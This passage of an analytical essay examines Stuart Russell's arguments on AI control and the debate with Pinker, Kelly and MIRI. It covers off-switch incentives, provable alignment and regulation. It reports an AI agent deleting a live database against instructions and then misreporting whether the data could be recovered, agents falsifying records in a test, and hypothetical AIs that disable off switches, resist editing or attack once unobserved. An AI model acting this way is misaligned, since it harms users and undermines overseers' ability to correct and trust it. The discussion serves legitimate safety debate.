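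But fusion reactors and AI systems can differ in what happens after a failure. If confinement fails, the plasma hits the wall and cools in a fraction of a second, and fusion stops. The reactor can be damaged, but it holds only a few grams of fuel and has no chain reaction to run away. A misaligned AI may keep working and making money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, for instance, would keep raising revenue while it ruined the community's well-being. The incentive Russell described works best on obvious failures, such as a household robot cooking the cat. He also admitted that he didn't know whether well-behaved systems would remain so as they became more intelligent.

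Fission is a closer match because a fission reactor's containment building is a separate structure, and the reactor can run without it. The first reactor, which Szilard helped to design, ran under the stands of a Chicago sports field and had no containment building.

Russell's comparison later moved in this direction. In a New York Times article, reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he described a nuclear explosion as an uncontrolled form of nuclear power. In 2023 he told the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos that developing general AI without a way to control it would be like generating energy from uncontained explosions because containment was too difficult. These later versions drop the most attractive part of the fusion comparison, the idea that researchers must solve safety to get anything that works, but they make a better case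 for outside rules.

### "Provably aligned"

A few months after the essay, Russell told Quanta that his call for "provably aligned" AI was "deliberately provocative", because proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped to show that a machine had learned enough of our values to be unable to do great harm, even if it missed some details.

Russell planned to get those values through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's behaviour and works out what score the person is trying to raise, without receiving any rewards itself. For example, a robot that watches its owner get up, make coffee and then look happy should learn that its owner values coffee in the morning.

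The proof itself is harder. Russell's model was air traffic control, where engineers can try to prove that a program will never let two aircraft collide. They assume only that aircraft accelerate within certain limits, and the theorem holds as long as real aircraft do. He thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, could never change its goal of raising the score, because it could act only inside the game. If it had a robot arm, it might tamper with the console that displays the score, and the proof would have to rule that out.

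Programs that rewrite themselves pose a further problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. We can still prove things about particular programs, but the designer of a self-rewriting program would have to limit what it could become, and Russell said that little was known about how to do this.

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. He argued in the New York Times that such machines would let people switch them off, because the machines would try to avoid doing whatever gave people a reason to switch them off.

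For example, suppose the delivery robot that earlier blocked its off switch is considering a short cut through a garden. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner would approve, with a utility of 10, and a 20 per cent chance that the owner would hate it, with a utility of −20. If the robot disables the switch and goes, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner stops it only when the short cut is unwelcome, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, because the owner knows whether the short cut is welcome and the robot doesn't.

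This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the 8 becomes 8 − 12*e*, and the robot does better by disabling the switch when *e* is more than one third. The advantage also disappears if the robot becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, of what its owner wants.

As of 2026, no one has proved that any leading AI system is aligned. Developers instead test their models and watch how they behave. Russell is still working on what Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes as "provably safe" general-purpose AI, but he presents it as an alternative to today's black-box systems, so even if he succeeds, we might not learn much about those systems.

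AI can now produce long computer-checked proofs, so a shortage of people to write them is no longer the main obstacle. But someone still has to state the theorem, and that would require a formal definition of harm, a model of the world that includes people, and a way to tell what a huge trained network is pursuing. Russell describes a more modest goal in eforum2025's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), where he says he is trying to build systems that are "happy to be turned off".

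### From research goals to binding rules

Russell wrote in 2014 that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected". He wanted to persuade his colleagues instead. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed it, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money Elon Musk contributed.

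In 2023 Russell signed the open letter that Lanier refused to sign, which asked for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. On Radio Davos he denied that the letter would ban AI research and said he wanted companies to wait until regulation had caught up. He also proposed binding rules that would forbid AI systems to impersonate humans and penalize companies whose systems give the public medical or legal advice that an unlicensed person could not give. He argued that a company shouldn't release a system it can't make obey the rules, just as we wouldn't accept a nuclear plant operator's excuse that it was difficult to stop the plant exploding.

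This doesn't strictly contradict the essay, because a rule about releasing products is not a rule about basic research. But Russell also said that companies should not develop general AI at all until they know how to control it. That comes close to regulating research, since training a large model is both an experiment and a way of making a product. He mentioned as a hopeful sign a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company would not be training GPT-5, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6.

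Russell has also changed the burden of proof. In 2014 a critic had only to argue convincingly that the risk was more than infinitesimal. In the 2025 article on eforum2025, he compares superintelligence to an aeroplane that has to work perfectly for ever without a test flight, and says that we can't board it unless we are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job. Regulators accept a very small chance that a real aircraft will crash, partly because investigators can study the wreckage and correct the design. Nobody could do that after a disaster that killed everyone.

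## What did the other Edge contributors say, and how well were they answered?

Edge lists eighteen people who commented on Lanier's talk. Russell comes seventeenth, just before Kai Krause, so he could respond to most of the other comments, which were not reactions to his. No contributor appears to have replied to his essay on Edge. MIRI, which had already published its own criticism of the conversation, called the essay "a nice reply" and noted that it made some of the same points. Elsewhere online, one reader welcomed it as common sense after finding the comments by Steven Pinker and Michael Shermer disappointing.

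Russell described a later reaction in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast. He said a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, had written that everyone thought Russell was nuts five years earlier, but that he was right.

### Moore's law

Brooks had objected that human-level AI was probably centuries away. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued this way. It said that some parts of AI had advanced quickly and others had not, and that nobody had the data to draw a curve for most of them.

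MIRI also cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. MIRI and Bostrom put more weight on later dates, but thought making such a machine safe would take several decades of preparation. Russell also counted "blunt applications of Moore's law" among the unconvincing arguments. Smolin's objection therefore does not apply to MIRI or Russell, although others, notably the futurist Ray Kurzweil, did argue from exponential trends in computing.

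Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, was reassured by the lack of evidence that AI was improving exponentially. In *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, the copy of his comment on his website, The Technium, he recalls asking AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in processors and data, but nobody had a unit for measuring the resulting intelligence. Kelly concluded that people had decades to prepare. That doesn't follow, because nobody can tell how long we have without measuring how fast AI is improving.

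### Would a machine want to take over?

In the passage that MIRI quotes, Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, complains that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. Despots want to dominate, in his view, because natural selection shaped the human brain, and a machine has no such history.

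MIRI agreed with Pinker's premise that a system's intelligence and its goals are separate matters, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. But Pinker had ruled out only a craving for power, and MIRI was worried that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. Even a machine that just calculates digits of pi, like Minsky's, would have a reason to get rid of people, because they might build bombs or competing AIs.

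MIRI went too far in calling world conquest "a really good idea for almost any goal function". Conquering the world first would be a very bad plan for a machine that has to deliver one parcel by noon. The argument works only if more power would keep serving the machine's goal and the machine is strong enough to seize power without giving up much.

Pinker took up the instrumental argument in the Future of Life Institute discussion. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony. The phone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. The bee is a better one, but it fits Russell's claim that a machine would protect itself only for the sake of its task. A bee's death serves the colony, so the bee has no reason to avoid it. A designer who wants a machine to give way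 as readily has to give it the right goal, which is the problem Russell started with.

### Can engineers just change the algorithm?

In the Technium version of his comment, Kelly calls the whole matter "an engineering problem". As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. If one did, he wrote, they would change its algorithm, just as people correct one another's mistakes.

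MIRI answered with the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated systems nearly bankrupted it "faster than any human could react". According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's technicians had failed to copy new code onto one of eight servers in 2012, and the old code on that server sent out millions of unwanted orders over 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The cause was a botched installation, hardly a decision by an AI, and Knight's staff did react in time to intervene. But they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the losses worse. This counts against Kelly's assumption that people who see a fault will know which algorithm to change.

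A more recent case fits Kelly's claim better. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones. So an AI has now made a decision that its creators regretted, and they responded much as Kelly said they would. It helped that the damage was obvious and fell on one customer. Engineers can't correct a fault they don't know about, and the agents that cheated in OpenAI's hacking test falsified their records.

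Kelly also doubted that an AI would ever lock people out. He could not see how being unalterable would help it, and thought it might just as easily decide to let anyone edit it. MIRI's answer, that an agent can better achieve its present goals if nobody changes them, gives a reason to expect an AI to lock people out rather than let them edit it. Kelly came close to this answer himself. He observed that people can't easily rewrite their own minds, and suggested that they evolved this way because tampering with the "basic operating system" was harmful. He said that AIs may need the same protection, which would make being hard to alter an advantage.

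He preferred to treat teaching machines as an opportunity. Human ethics are "sloppy, slippery, inconsistent", he wrote, and we would have to work out what we believe before we could program it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the same task more warily. In the paragraph that MIRI said it agreed with most, she accepted that the benefits and the perils were equally real. Questions such as how a machine should look after frail old people, or whom it should kill on a battlefield, would need slow inquiry by ethicists, jurists, computer scientists and others. AAAI had been holding panels on them for five years.

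McCorduck expected the answers to be open to revision. Nobody seems to have responded to this point, but it makes Russell's problem harder. If people keep revising their ethics, an objective that captured human values perfectly when written would later become wrong. Russell's later proposal, a machine that remains uncertain about what people want, suits this situation better than the fixed utility function in his essay.

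### Would a clever machine be so literal?

Pinker has kept up the argument longer than any of the others. By 2019 he was answering the King Midas story directly, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He considers an AI that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that turns everything into paper clips. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet too stupid to understand what people meant. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and grasping a speaker's intention are part of intelligence, rather than extras that engineers could forget to add.

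Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute discussion that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean always behaving as we would wish. Under that definition there is no danger, but there is also no known way to build an intelligent machine.

Russell could have added that Pinker's 2019 position conflicts with his 2014 one. If intelligence does not supply goals, a machine can understand exactly what its owner meant and still not act on it. Some online readers of Russell's essay argued about the same point in November 2014. One of them thought that a machine with a motive to interpret its instructions correctly would study human values to do so. This is a reasonable hope, and it may describe today's language models fairly well, but the motive would then make the machine safe, rather than its intelligence.

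Pinker also argued in 2020 that all the frightening stories involve a machine with a single goal, while even stupid artefacts have several. A car has to get from A to B, but engineers also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called this a red herring, because a machine with many goals still has to rank the possible outcomes, and the ranking works like a single goal.

Suppose a route planner adds the minutes of driving to twice the litres of fuel and picks the route with the lowest total. One route takes 30 minutes and 4 litres, for a total of 38. Another takes 25 minutes and 6 litres, for a total of 37, so the planner picks it. The planner has two goals but a single score, and if the faster route passes a sleeping village, the noise doesn't affect the choice. A programmer can add 3 points for noise, which makes the slower route the better one, but there will still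 be something else that nobody has thought of. Russell's example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it as a human value, because nobody is proposing to change it, but plenty of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

The catalytic converter supports Russell's argument. Manufacturers sold cars for decades without one, and added it only after exhaust had polluted whole cities and governments had set limits. Engineers do add missing goals, as Pinker says, but often after the damage has occurred.

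Pinker made a stronger point when he said that nobody would build the machines in these stories. Russell did not claim that anybody would. He said that Bostrom's paper-clip machine was a thought experiment, and that such examples were meant to stop people from assuming that some simple objective would solve the problem. But showing why simple objectives fail doesn't establish how likely a real company is to deploy a dangerous machine.

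### Would anyone notice in time?

Pinker (2015) argued from ordinary engineering practice in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to that year's Edge question. He found it bizarre to think that roboticists would leave out safeguards when the makers of table saws and space heaters did not. He also considered an AI so good at getting energy that it neglected human safety. He replied that progress was "hype-defyingly slow", so there would be plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

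His 2019 chapter has better evidence. By his figures, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have dropped by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. But this method works only when people can recover from the accidents, and Russell's essay concerned an irreversible one.

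Sendhil Mullainathan, who also commented on Lanier's talk, raised a different difficulty the following year. In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015) point out that programmers understand every step an algorithm takes, but that it takes billions of steps. Being able to adjust an algorithm is less useful to people who don't know which part to change.

Russell doubted that testing could give much confidence. In the Future of Life Institute discussion, he said that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic error (in division, though he remembered it as multiplication). To test a superhuman machine properly, engineers would have to simulate the world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker countered that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict, it is also too complicated for the machine,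 which would have to learn by experiment in real time.

That is a good reply to anyone who imagines an all-knowing AI, but a machine can do harm with much less knowledge. Russell gave an example. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him there was no real risk, because only a very foolish developer would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which rewards a system for showing people whatever they will click on. LeCun said Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the wrong objective. By Russell's account, the programs that choose what people see on social media don't know that human beings exist, but learn to manipulate them anyway. Facebook did notice the fault, as Pinker would expect, but only after billions of people had used the system.

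Pinker and Russell also disagreed about how much attention a small risk deserves. Pinker complained that if extinction is bad enough to justify worrying about any probability above zero, we should also prepare for toxic killer gerbils. This is a fair objection to Russell's phrase "more-than-infinitesimal". Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would make sense to ask whether that was a good idea. His reply is better than his original phrase because it ties the concern to what people are building rather than to any danger somebody can imagine.

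By the end, Russell and Pinker agreed more than their examples suggest. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker agreed that engineers should test systems and look for failures in advance, and admitted that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. He still thought that "existential" was an unhelpful word for the problem and that the clever people working on it would do more good on climate change.

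### Pinker in 2026

Pinker (2026) is still sceptical. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paper-clip machine. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that Pinker had doubted at each stage that AI would get much better. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker had argued over whether larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These results don't affect Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but they do undermine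 his argument about safeguards, because in 2015 he expected slow progress to give engineers time to add them.

Pinker's name appeared first among the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, which does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind. The signatories accuse the AI company Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. They call the company's conduct reckless and its safety branding misleading, but they do not claim that AI is likely to cause extinction. Someone who thinks Anthropic's warning is exaggerated could still sign, on the grounds that a company that believes its own warning should not be racing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

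Five days later Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, again distinguished AI safety from AI doom. He opens with a scenario from 2025 in which a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He quotes it because he finds it absurd. But the AI in the scenario waits to attack until its makers believe they have solved alignment, and Pinker's confidence in testing assumes that an AI will behave the same whether or not people are checking it.
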